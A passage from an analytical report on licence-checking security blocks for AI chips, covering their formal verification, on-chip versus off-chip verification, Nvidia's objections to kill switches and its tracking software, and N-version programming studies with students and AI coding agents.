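at every tick. Just after a reset, all three counts are zero, so the claim holds. If it holds at one tick, it also holds at the next. Accepting a licence adds L to both sides, and permitting an operation moves one unit from a to u. The subtraction cannot wrap, because the block permits an operation only if a(t) is at least 1. The addition cannot wrap either, because the block accepts a licence only if the counter has room. Since a(t) is never negative, u(t) can never exceed L·n(t), so the chip never performs more operations than its licences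 allow. The same argument works for a counter of any width.

If a designer keeps the one-tick delay for speed, the block must permit an operation only if a(t) > g(t−1), to allow for any subtraction still due. This counter is also correct, but a first attempt at induction would fail. The tool would find a state with an allowance of zero and a subtraction due, in which the next tick wraps the counter. The real circuit can never reach that state, but the engineer has to prove this first by showing that a(t) is always at least g(t−1). An algorithm called IC3 searches for such supporting facts automatically, and *SecIC3* (2026) adapts it to hardware security.

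These properties would still let the block accept the same licence twice, because n(t) counts acceptances. The specification must also require the block to generate a new nonce after accepting one licence and before accepting another. This kind of omission is easy to make. HACMS testers found a replay attack by hand, and Draper Laboratory then showed that its model checker could find it too.

### Why size matters

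A circuit with n stored bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A 64-bit counter and a 128-bit nonce together have 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is too many for any tool to list. Model checkers instead turn the problem into a long logical formula and use a solver to check whether any combination of zeros and ones satisfies it. This can take exponentially long in the worst case, but solvers are often much faster. Fisher and colleagues report that, on the same machine, the best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems and the best solver of 2011 took 40 seconds.

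Some circuits are therefore easier to verify than their number of states suggests. A 64-bit allowance counter is easy to verify by induction because it only adds and subtracts. Circuits are harder to verify when many bits affect one another in complicated ways, and every extra feature adds ways for them to interact.

Multiplication is notoriously hard for simple automatic methods to verify. A bit near the middle of a product depends on nearly every bit of both inputs and on a long chain of carries. Checking one ECDSA signature takes thousands of multiplications of 256-bit numbers, each with 2⁵¹² possible pairs of inputs. Using a solver to find two numbers that multiply to a given result amounts to factoring that result, and some encryption depends on factoring being hard. A theorem prover avoids the search by using algebra, much as one can prove that long multiplication works for any number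 of digits without trying every pair of numbers.

These proofs take a lot of skilled labour. Fisher and colleagues compare several pieces of verified software:

| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 operating-system core | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 |
| CertiKOS, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 |
| SHA-256/HMAC, which authenticates messages | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not given |
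| RockSalt, which checks untrusted browser code | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 |

Although RTL may need more or less proof per line than software, the table suggests that a small team could verify a few hundred lines but not a whole AI chip. Few people can do this work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts in the world. With five designs, much of the work would have to be done separately for each, although they could share the mathematics of the elliptic curve.

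seL4 took far more work than CompCert, which needed three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons: the correct behaviour of an operating-system core takes a long time to write down, and its parts are hard to separate. A licence-checking block should be easier on both counts. Its specification would probably fit on a page, and its random number generator, signature checker and counter have little to do with one another. They also advise writing the design and its proof together, because verifying an existing design is harder. A chipmaker that bought five finished blocks and then tried to verify them would lose this advantage.

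A block that stores a secret, such as a symmetric key, needs an additional proof that its outputs do not reveal the secret. One way to prove this is to run two copies of the design with different keys in the model checker and show that an observer cannot tell them apart. This doubles the number of stored bits in the model. Petrie's main block stores only a public key, so it does not need this proof.

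### What a minimal block gives up

A minimal block leaves out firmware, updates, configuration and debug access. Without replaceable firmware, it does not need the firmware protections that Petrie's 2024 scheme depends on. If the block contains a tiny processor, its program is fixed in the circuit, and engineers can verify the program and circuit together. Petrie adds that wiring in the public key reduces the risk of someone installing the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose.

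Debug access is harder to remove. Engineers usually connect a chip's stored bits in long chains so that a factory tester can load and read them. An attacker who could use such a chain might load a full allowance. Tools often add these chains after the RTL is finished, so a proof about the RTL alone would not cover them. The chipmaker can leave the chains out of the block or permanently disconnect them after testing. Leaving them out makes manufacturing defects harder to find, and undetected defects could cause false locks.

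Guarantee processors take the opposite approach to updates. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that the processor should block the chip unless the owner regularly installs new firmware, for example every three months. Davidad wants rules that can change as often as every ten minutes, so that authorities can respond to an emergency. His proposed device is therefore much larger than a minimal block, although he relies on the same evidence about proof. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that a dedicated guarantee processor would still be easier to audit than a whole AI chip, because it can be smaller and simpler and its makers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. But it has to run general-purpose programs and accept updates securely, and auditors have to check both.

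Nobody can patch a fixed block, so if someone finds a bypass after manufacture, the chipmaker can correct only future chips. *Technical Options* estimates that a change to the hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading designs, and that the older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. An attacker could exploit the flaw throughout that time. AI tools may also find flaws that human auditors missed. *Mjolnir* (2026) uses AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in the firmware and RTL of similar security circuits. If the block's public key is also fixed, the authorizer cannot replace it when someone steals the matching private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage but does not repair it.

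Patching would not always help. A bug that lets a chip run without a licence might also let it run without a required update, especially if the same counter enforces both. Attackers might also get in through the update system, and whoever signs the updates can weaken the lock or use it against the chip's owner. Updates help most when defenders find a flaw first and owners cooperate, so they do little about smuggled chips.

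They are also the only way to correct a specification once the chips are in use. At the end of HACMS, some of the remaining vulnerabilities came from specifications that did not describe what the designers wanted. Engineers have to find such mistakes in a fixed block before production starts, and proving the circuit correct will not reveal them.

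## The case against relying on locks inside the chip

Proofs and extra designs can both improve a lock inside the AI chip. Some researchers doubt that the lock belongs there, because the chipmaker has to build it together with the accelerator and cannot repair it after the sale. Nvidia, which would have to build the lock, argues that no chip should contain one.

### One chip for the work and the policing

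In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask how one state could check that another is following an agreed rule on AI, such as a duty to test large models before release. The state being checked may own the data centres, may have designed the chips and may have strong reasons to cheat. In on-chip verification, AI chips record their own work or refuse to run without approval. This method relies mainly on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Designers could also require a licence, which would bring the chip close to Petrie's proposal.

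Any device used for checking can have security flaws, but Baker and colleagues think the problem is especially bad when the same chip does the work and checks it. Customers buy AI chips for speed, and security features can slow a chip down or delay its release. A company that wants to improve the security features may have to delay, replace or find new suppliers for the whole AI chip. A flaw discovered after the sale is even worse, because replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

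Baker and colleagues also criticize how companies design these chips today. The security experts they interviewed often recommended a hardware security module, a part of the chip used only for security, but Nvidia's AI chips use a processor that also handles other tasks. Academics told them that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. They call the record of hardware security features mixed at best, though they note that some products, such as iPhones, have improved.

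A RAND working paper, based partly on 18 expert interviews, concludes that on-chip mechanisms, especially complex or changeable ones, will probably have "irreparable design flaws" unless someone makes a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. It allows that existing features may turn out to be secure enough. The paper had not gone through formal peer review.

Petrie's block avoids some of these problems. It is a fixed circuit with one job, so it is much closer to the dedicated module the experts wanted than to the software-driven features that Baker and colleagues mostly discuss. Placing it where the chip's timing has room to spare should also limit the loss of speed. But fixing a flaw in the block still requires making a new chip.

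### What it would take to trust the chip

Baker and colleagues think a long effort could overcome these problems. It would start with openly published, heavily vetted designs for the security features. Skilled attackers would test these designs before chipmakers put them into leading chips. In the meantime, states could use other ways of checking.

The appendix on security describes four tasks: disclosing the design, confirming that the real chip matches it, searching it for vulnerabilities and dealing with any found. To confirm a match, inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. A modern chip can have 100 layers, so they could save time by stripping many copies of the chip, each to a different depth. They could also scan only the security circuit, if they confirm that it controls the chip and is not a decoy.

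This inspection destroys the chips, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a saboteur inside the factory wants to alter 10,000 chips, the scale that most concerns Petrie, or 1% of a production run of one million. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and their scans reliably reveal the alteration, the chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At $30,000 each, the 300 chips would cost $9 million.

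A state that distrusts the designer must also check that the published design contains no backdoor. Baker and colleagues suggest formally verifying a narrow design, using better proof tools than exist today, and having outside testers attack it. A small block suits both methods. Recovering from a flaw is the hardest task for a block that nobody can patch or give a new key, because the only options are to stop using the chip or to rely on other ways of checking.

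### Devices outside the chip

Baker and colleagues suggest putting the checks in separate devices, which manufacturers could design for security and add to existing chips. Rival states could examine the same simple, public design and oversee its production. Dedicated security devices have also had serious flaws, but their makers do not have to trade security against an AI chip's performance.

One such device is a network tap, which records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare the sample with the program the owner claims to have run. Tapping every chip would mean redesigning connections that carry terabytes per second, some of which are packaged with the chip. Connections between servers are easier to tap, but they carry 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm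 from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Another option is to measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides had secured, then check whether the declared work accounts for all the power used. They could miss a violation small enough to fall within the margin of error. On-chip features could eventually be more precise because they have direct access to the code and data, so Baker and colleagues would combine them with off-chip devices, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

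Taps and sensors detect misuse but do not stop it, and a smuggler would not install them. For hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracing chips from the factory to their destruction, or sealing whole servers in tamper-proof enclosures that block prohibited work. The sealed server still contains a lock, but outside the AI chip, so anyone who wants stolen chips to stop working still has to decide where to put the lock. Ansari compares two of the options. A single guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure, while Petrie's blocks have redundancy but are exposed across the chip.

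### Nvidia's case against kill switches

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by Reber on Nvidia's blog, sets out the company's position. He calls a kill switch wired into a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control, and an open invitation for disaster." Nvidia's processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management, so a hostile actor who gained control of the switch could do great damage. Reber argues that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can compromise a system or shut it down, and that a hardwired kill switch creates such a weakness.

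Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip designed to give the US government access through a store of keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and he says the government's access undermined users' confidence. He contrasts such controls with optional software that users manage, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

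Petrie's design addresses part of this. With thousands of blocks, breaking one does not unlock the chip, and a block that holds only a public key has no secret to steal. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is also imperfect, because someone who stole a licence key could run chips without permission but could not decrypt anyone's data.

However, extra blocks make the chip harder to unlock, and Reber also worries about someone locking it. An authorizer can stop every chip within days by ceasing to issue licences, however many blocks each chip has. Petrie's design has no remote control, but an owner who cannot get a licence is in much the same position as the driver with the locked brake. Reber's objection to secret switches is weaker here, because a government could require the blocks openly and publish their design.

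Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells chips around the world and a foreign customer who fears a shutdown may buy from someone else. Reber himself warns that kill switches would damage trust in American technology. But locks could also increase sales. Petrie suggested in 2024 that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

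### Location software and China's suspicions

Nvidia has since begun to require some customers to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on its servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Before the location feature was released, TRT World reported that the feature would estimate where a chip is from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a chip off or change how it behaves.

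In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to some overseas cloud companies that specialize in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. For comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the new requirement takes effect, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has not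 disclosed any penalties.

For these customers, the software is no longer optional, which weakens the distinction Reber drew. The software still differs from a lock because a chip works without it. A company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to comply, but a smuggler can leave the software out. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

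The software could still make it harder to hide missing chips. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes an American prosecution in which the accused allegedly used replica servers to fool inspectors. On Nvidia's two latest chip generations, the software can check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, and a replica should fail that check.

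TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location checks could act as back doors into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. A licence-checking block could stop the chip and has to send messages out, so it would give the regulator more to worry about.

Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that owners may worry about leaks, especially if they keep their data centres off the internet. That figure fits a chip with about 1,000 blocks. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and each sends a 16-byte nonce, the total is 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes each time a data centre with 10,000 chips renews its licences. An owner cannot tell a random nonce from encrypted data, so a maliciously designed block could use it to send out secrets. Petrie's stored-counter block avoids this because the owner can predict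 every nonce and refuse to pass on any that differ.

### What correct blocks would not solve

An attacker could still alter the hardware even if every security block on a chip were free of logic bugs and no computing path avoided the blocks. Petrie argues that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to alter chips with features below seven nanometres. He also suggests keeping several copies of the usage allowance in each block and hiding some blocks inside the stacked memory beside the processor. Nobody has tested these defences on a working licence-checking block.

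Ansari thinks demanding hardware that nobody can tamper with is unrealistic. He would settle for hardware that reveals tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it monitors nuclear sites. That works in a data centre that inspectors can visit, but it does little about smuggled chips, which inspectors may never see again. The security blocks in those chips have to withstand tampering themselves.

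The licence keys are another weakness outside the blocks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central authority that would approve or refuse more computing according to current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. It identifies forged licences as a major danger. Petrie leaves open who should decide, but suggests that several parties share the power to sign. If any k of n parties can issue a licence, a thief must steal k keys to forge one, and n − k + 1 parties can stop all licences by refusing to sign. If three of five must sign, both numbers are three. Requiring all five makes theft much harder but lets any one party shut down every chip.

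Someone could also destroy the keys, which would disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries or regions, although each backup is another place where a thief could try to steal the keys. To reduce the danger of misuse between rival states, Baker and colleagues suggest that each state approve its own licences on a known set of chips, which the other side would monitor without a veto. This would prevent either state from shutting down the other's data centres, but it would also prevent them from using licences to enforce the agreement.

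Finally, blocks do nothing about chips already sold without them. Petrie's firmware scheme might cover some of these, such as the H100, but only if the owner installs it. Taps and sensors could cover others in data centres that cooperate. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had blocks, the older chips would provide half the computing power after ten months and a sixteenth after forty. But their owners could still use them, and Baker and colleagues expect more efficient algorithms to let the same chips do more over time.

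## Do separate teams make the same mistakes?

The earlier figure of 0.00032 for the chance of defeating five designs is valid only if their bugs are unrelated. Nobody seems to have asked several teams to design the same security block and then compared their errors. Software engineers have run similar experiments with programs since the 1980s. The results weaken the case for the 0.00032 figure more than the case for using several designs.

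The experiments grew out of N-version programming, Avizienis's proposal to run several different programs for one job. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Separate teams write the versions from the same specification without contact, and a computer runs all of them on every input and uses the majority answer. With three versions, the system tolerates any error that only one team made.

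### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson suspected that people who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had 27 students each write the same program in Pascal. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and none were allowed to discuss the work. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It tests 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 outputs. Another team had already used the specification in an experiment, so Knight and Leveson could remove its ambiguities beforehand.

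Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the shared errors the experiment was designed to detect. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, while the worst failed 9,656 cases. The failures tended to fall on the same cases. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of them.

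Some of this would happen by chance. If program i fails a random case with probability pᵢ and the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

If P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, then the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 cases in a million. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

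Programs written far apart still failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed 323 cases, and one from California failed all of those too. The group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same errors as others.

Knight and Leveson found 45 errors, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. The unshared errors they describe are ordinary slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a value in a list. The shared errors were subtler. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, accounted for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

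Knight and Leveson suggest that these errors arose because some parts of a problem are harder than others for nearly everyone. They do not blame the specification. When asked which parts had troubled them most, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. If so, the bugs left in five carefully audited blocks would be more alike than the bugs in five rough drafts.

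### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students rejected the experiment, and Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought the student programmers had worked casually, with no common method and too little testing, so the results were little evidence about N-version programming done properly. They preferred their own study at UCLA, in which six two-person teams were paid to spend a summer writing flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 errors the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

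Knight and Leveson reply that their students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also object to counting identical errors, because a voting system fails when several programs go wrong on the same input, and different errors can cause that. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams little room to differ.

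Their best evidence is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. That seems to settle the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. It remained unclear whether a stricter process would produce fewer shared errors, because nobody had compared two processes on the same problem.

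The UCLA figures also give some support to the worry about testing. After acceptance, testers found five more errors, two of which were identical. One pair in five errors is a much larger share than one pair in 82, although the numbers are tiny. Knight and Leveson add that a later study of eight programs found extensive testing unlikely to catch the errors that made programs fail together.

Les Hatton accepted in 1997 that separately written programs fail together, but argued that several ordinary versions are still better than one excellent version. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed an average of 698 cases in a million, while a group of three that voted failed an average of 37. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about one. Hatton thought the 19-fold improvement from voting was still more than a developer could expect from spending the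 same effort on a single program.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, dispute how general Hatton's finding is. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as the individual programs improved. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, the advantage first fell from 19-fold to 7-fold and later rose as high as 92-fold. In the NASA data, voting gave its smallest advantage, twofold, under the test conditions where the programs were most reliable, and a 64-fold advantage where they failed about 170 times as often. A chipmaker will want every block to be highly reliable before adding a second design, and the evidence is mixed on how much the second design would then help.

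Reliability also varied a good deal around the averages, and some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that Lui Sha compared the two strategies under a limited development schedule and almost always favoured one reliable version over three.

### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Experiments like these were rare because of their cost, since every new version needs another programmer. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, replaced the students with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct programs. Using 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), they tried 69 combinations. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests, and they ran those 48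 programs on a million random cases.

| Per million cases | Students (1986) | AI agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 126 | 115.36 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387.44 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | 37 | 130.99 |
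| Average for three under independence | About 1 | About 0.3 |

The AI programs were more often free of detected errors than the students' programs, but voting reduced their failures only threefold, compared with 19-fold for the students. The voting result shows shared failures more clearly than the rate of coincident failures, which was 3.7 times what independence predicts for the AI programs and ten times for the students. That rate counts a case once, whether two programs fail on it or twenty.

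One geometry mistake explains nearly all of this. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is huge when the points are nearly in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. The published counts suggest that 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake and that all 18 failed on the same 419 cases. With 18 such programs, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three would contain at least two of them, and the average group would fail 130.96 cases, almost exactly the measured figure.

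Voting still helped with errors that only one program made. The worst program failed 10,469 cases, but no group of three failed more than 419, and 68% of the groups never failed.

A clearer specification helps prevent only some shared errors. Ron and colleagues conclude that most of these errors come from weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports a narrower claim. They found ambiguity in two conditions about angles, where two readings agree in exact mathematics but differ once the program rounds. The circle mistake is an error in geometry that even a perfectly clear specification might not have prevented. For errors like this, somebody has to warn the designers about the mistake or test for it directly.

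### What changing the language, agent and model achieved

Ron and colleagues also checked whether programs from different sources failed differently. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs to compare. Both programs failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents. Pairs written in different programming languages gave a similar result, with 81 of 146 (55%) failing identically. The choice of Python, Rust or Pascal affects how likely some kinds of mistake are, but it doesn't correct a wrong formula.

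Choosing a good agent helped more than mixing agents. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed any test case, while 21 of the other 37 failed at least one. A buyer who had known to pick Codex would have done better with one program than with a typical group of three. But nobody could have known this before the million tests, and choosing the best agent from the results exaggerates its advantage. Using several agents protects a buyer who does not know which one is best.

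The experiment covers one problem with one program per combination, so another run might give quite different counts. Models learn from overlapping collections of text and code, in which the same wrong shortcut may appear many times. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be no more varied. It is therefore risky for a chipmaker to treat five blocks written by five AI systems as independent designs.

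### Why separate work still produces shared failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation of why separately written programs fail on the same inputs in 1985, before Knight and Leveson's full results appeared. It doesn't assume that the teams communicated or that the specification was wrong. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) derives it from the difficulty θ(x) of each input x, which is the chance that a newly written program will fail on x. If teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, so the chance that two programs both fail on x is θ(x)².

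The user does not know which input will come next, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Some inputs are almost always harder than others, so separate teams will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

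Suppose that 10% of cases are hard, with an error chance of 0.5, and the other 90% are easy, with an error chance of 0.01. One program then fails on a random case with probability 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059. If it fails, the case was probably hard, so a second program fails on the same case with probability 0.43 instead of 0.059.

| Number of programs | Chance that all fail on a random case | Chance under independence | Ratio |
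|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.0035 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0002 | 61 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0000007 | About 4,400 |

If the programs failed independently, each extra one would divide the risk by 17, and five would be about 80,000 times as safe as one. Here, five are about 19 times as safe. With more programs, the easy cases soon add almost nothing to the risk. Each program gets a hard case wrong half the time, so each one after the second only halves the risk.

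These formulas describe a system that fails only if every program in it fails. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor with two protection programs, either of which can shut the reactor down on its own. Blocks placed in series on a chip work the same way, because any one of them can stop the operation. They are therefore more like the reactor's programs than the voting systems in the experiments, where two faulty programs out of three are enough to cause a failure.

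### Giving the teams different methods

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, every team draws its program from the same pool of possible programs, so they all find the same inputs difficult. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped this assumption in 1989. If one team has to use method A and another has to use method B, each method has its own difficulty, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x). The chance that both programs fail on a random input becomes

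average of θ_A × θ_B = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens if the inputs that are hard with method A tend to be easy with method B. The two programs would then fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A has trouble with one tenth of the cases and method B with a different tenth, and the chance of error is again 0.5 on the difficult cases and 0.01 on the rest. Two programs written with method A fail together with probability 0.025, as before. One program from each method fail together with probability 0.0011, which is below the 0.0035 for independent programs. With five programs, the probability that all fail together is 0.0031 if all five use method A, 0.00006 if four use A and one uses B, and 0.0000013 if three use A and two use B. Littlewood and Miller proved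 more generally that if the methods are equally good and otherwise comparable, it is best to spread the programs over them as evenly as possible.

Negative correlation is possible, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming it in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two sets of experimental data. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in the other set, for which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived. If method B is worse than method A, a pair of programs written with A and B can be less reliable than a pair written with A alone. Even when the methods are equally good, forcing teams to work differently can increase the risk under two-out-of-three voting. A chip that attackers can use after disabling a majority of its blocks might have a similar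 problem.

Airbus used differently written flight-control software on its A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against this for the 777, because keeping the software teams apart would have restricted the contact with system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues know of no catastrophic failure caused by software design errors in systems with diverse programs, but they consider this only weak evidence that the diversity helped. Boeing's reasoning also applies to security blocks, since a designer who cannot freely ask what a sentence in the specification means may correctly implement a misreading of it. Knight and Leveson had their students send questions by email, and sent everyone the answer when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification.

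Ron and colleagues likewise think that changing the language, the agent and the model did not amount to changing the method, because the programs still had trouble with the same geometry. Petrie's alternative blocks differ more than these programs do, since some need no elliptic-curve arithmetic, but separate teams may still find the same parts of the usage allowance difficult.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

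All of these experiments measured how often programs fail on the same input, because a voting system sends every program the same input. An attacker trying to unlock a chip can send each block a different input, because each block requires its own licence. The attacker can therefore write a separate malformed licence to exploit the bug in each block. Defeating five designs requires a bug in each of them, but the five bugs can be unrelated.

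The students' programs show how much these two requirements can differ. Of the 27 programs, 21 failed at least once. There are 80,730 ways to choose five programs from 27, and in 20,349 of them (25%) all five have an error. The chance that five programs chosen at random all fail on the same random case is about eight in a billion. Even an attacker who could search all one million cases for one that defeats all five programs would succeed against fewer than 0.8% of the possible sets of five.

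All five programs have a detected error in only 1.2% of the possible choices of five AI programs, because more than half of the 48 never failed. But the circle mistake alone, if 18 programs made it, accounts for about two fifths of that 1.2%. The students made more mistakes than the AI agents, but rarely ones that a single input could exploit in five programs. When five of the agents' programs all had errors, an attacker who had found the common mistake could often have used it on all of them.

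| Five programs chosen at random | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| All five have a detected error | 25% | 1.2% |
| One test case defeats all five | Under 0.8% | About 0.5% |

These percentages are a poor guide to the actual risk for a chip, because verified blocks should contain fewer errors than student programs, and a million random tests will miss errors that a determined attacker could find. Coincident failures measure how far one exploit carries over to other designs, not whether each design is sound. A study could find no coincident failures among five blocks that each had a different exploitable bug.

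An attacker also cares much less about how often a bug causes a failure. One student's program failed twice in a million cases, and another's failed 9,656 times. The first would be thousands of times more reliable in normal use, but no safer than the second against someone who could read the design and work out the two inputs that make it fail.

If a bug makes the usage allowance roll over to its highest value, the block stays open for centuries, so the attacker can unlock the blocks one after another. Other bugs might let only a single operation through, and then timing matters. If that operation has to pass through five blocks in series, five separate bugs are useful only if the attacker can trigger them all for that operation.

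### How much one discovery helps with the next

Two designs can also contain the same mistake without being open to the same exploit. Four students compared cosines instead of angles, which made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 cases, but only eight cases made more than one of these programs fail. With the straight-line mistake, one program failed 231 cases and another failed 37, all of which were among the 231. An attacker who found an exploit for this mistake in the second program could reuse it on the first. An exploit picked at random from the first would have about a one in six chance of working on the second.

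An attacker who discovers that one team compared cosines will look for the same mistake in the other programs, and will probably find it much faster the second time. Counts of coincident failures do not measure this speedup. Defeating five designs therefore takes somewhere between the effort of one search and the effort of five, depending on how similar the underlying mistakes are.

*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* by Baudry and Monperrus (2014) describes more encouraging evidence from commercial software, where competing database systems and web servers have few failures in common. Garcia and colleagues studied security bugs in a US government database and found that using different operating systems helps a system withstand intrusions. Competing companies probably differ more than students who take similar courses. But these studies too are mainly about shared flaws, and every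 major operating system has had many flaws of its own.

The original arithmetic is still wrong when inputs can be chosen freely, because the Eckhardt–Lee argument also applies to whether every design has a bug, with whole jobs in place of inputs. Suppose the licence-checking job has an 80% chance of being straightforward, in which case each team has a 0.05 chance of leaving an exploitable bug. The other 20% of the time, the job contains a trap that raises each team's chance to 0.8. A single design then has the same risk as before, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. The chance that all five designs have a bug is 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.066. That is about 200 times the 0.00032 that independence gives, and about a third of the risk with one design.

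### Choosing the differences deliberately

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, defend using probability to reason about security. Although attacks are deliberate, defenders do not know when an attack will come or which weakness it will use, and attackers do not know everything about the system. Littlewood and Strigini think the protection an additional defence gives depends on how closely its failures are linked to those of the other defences.

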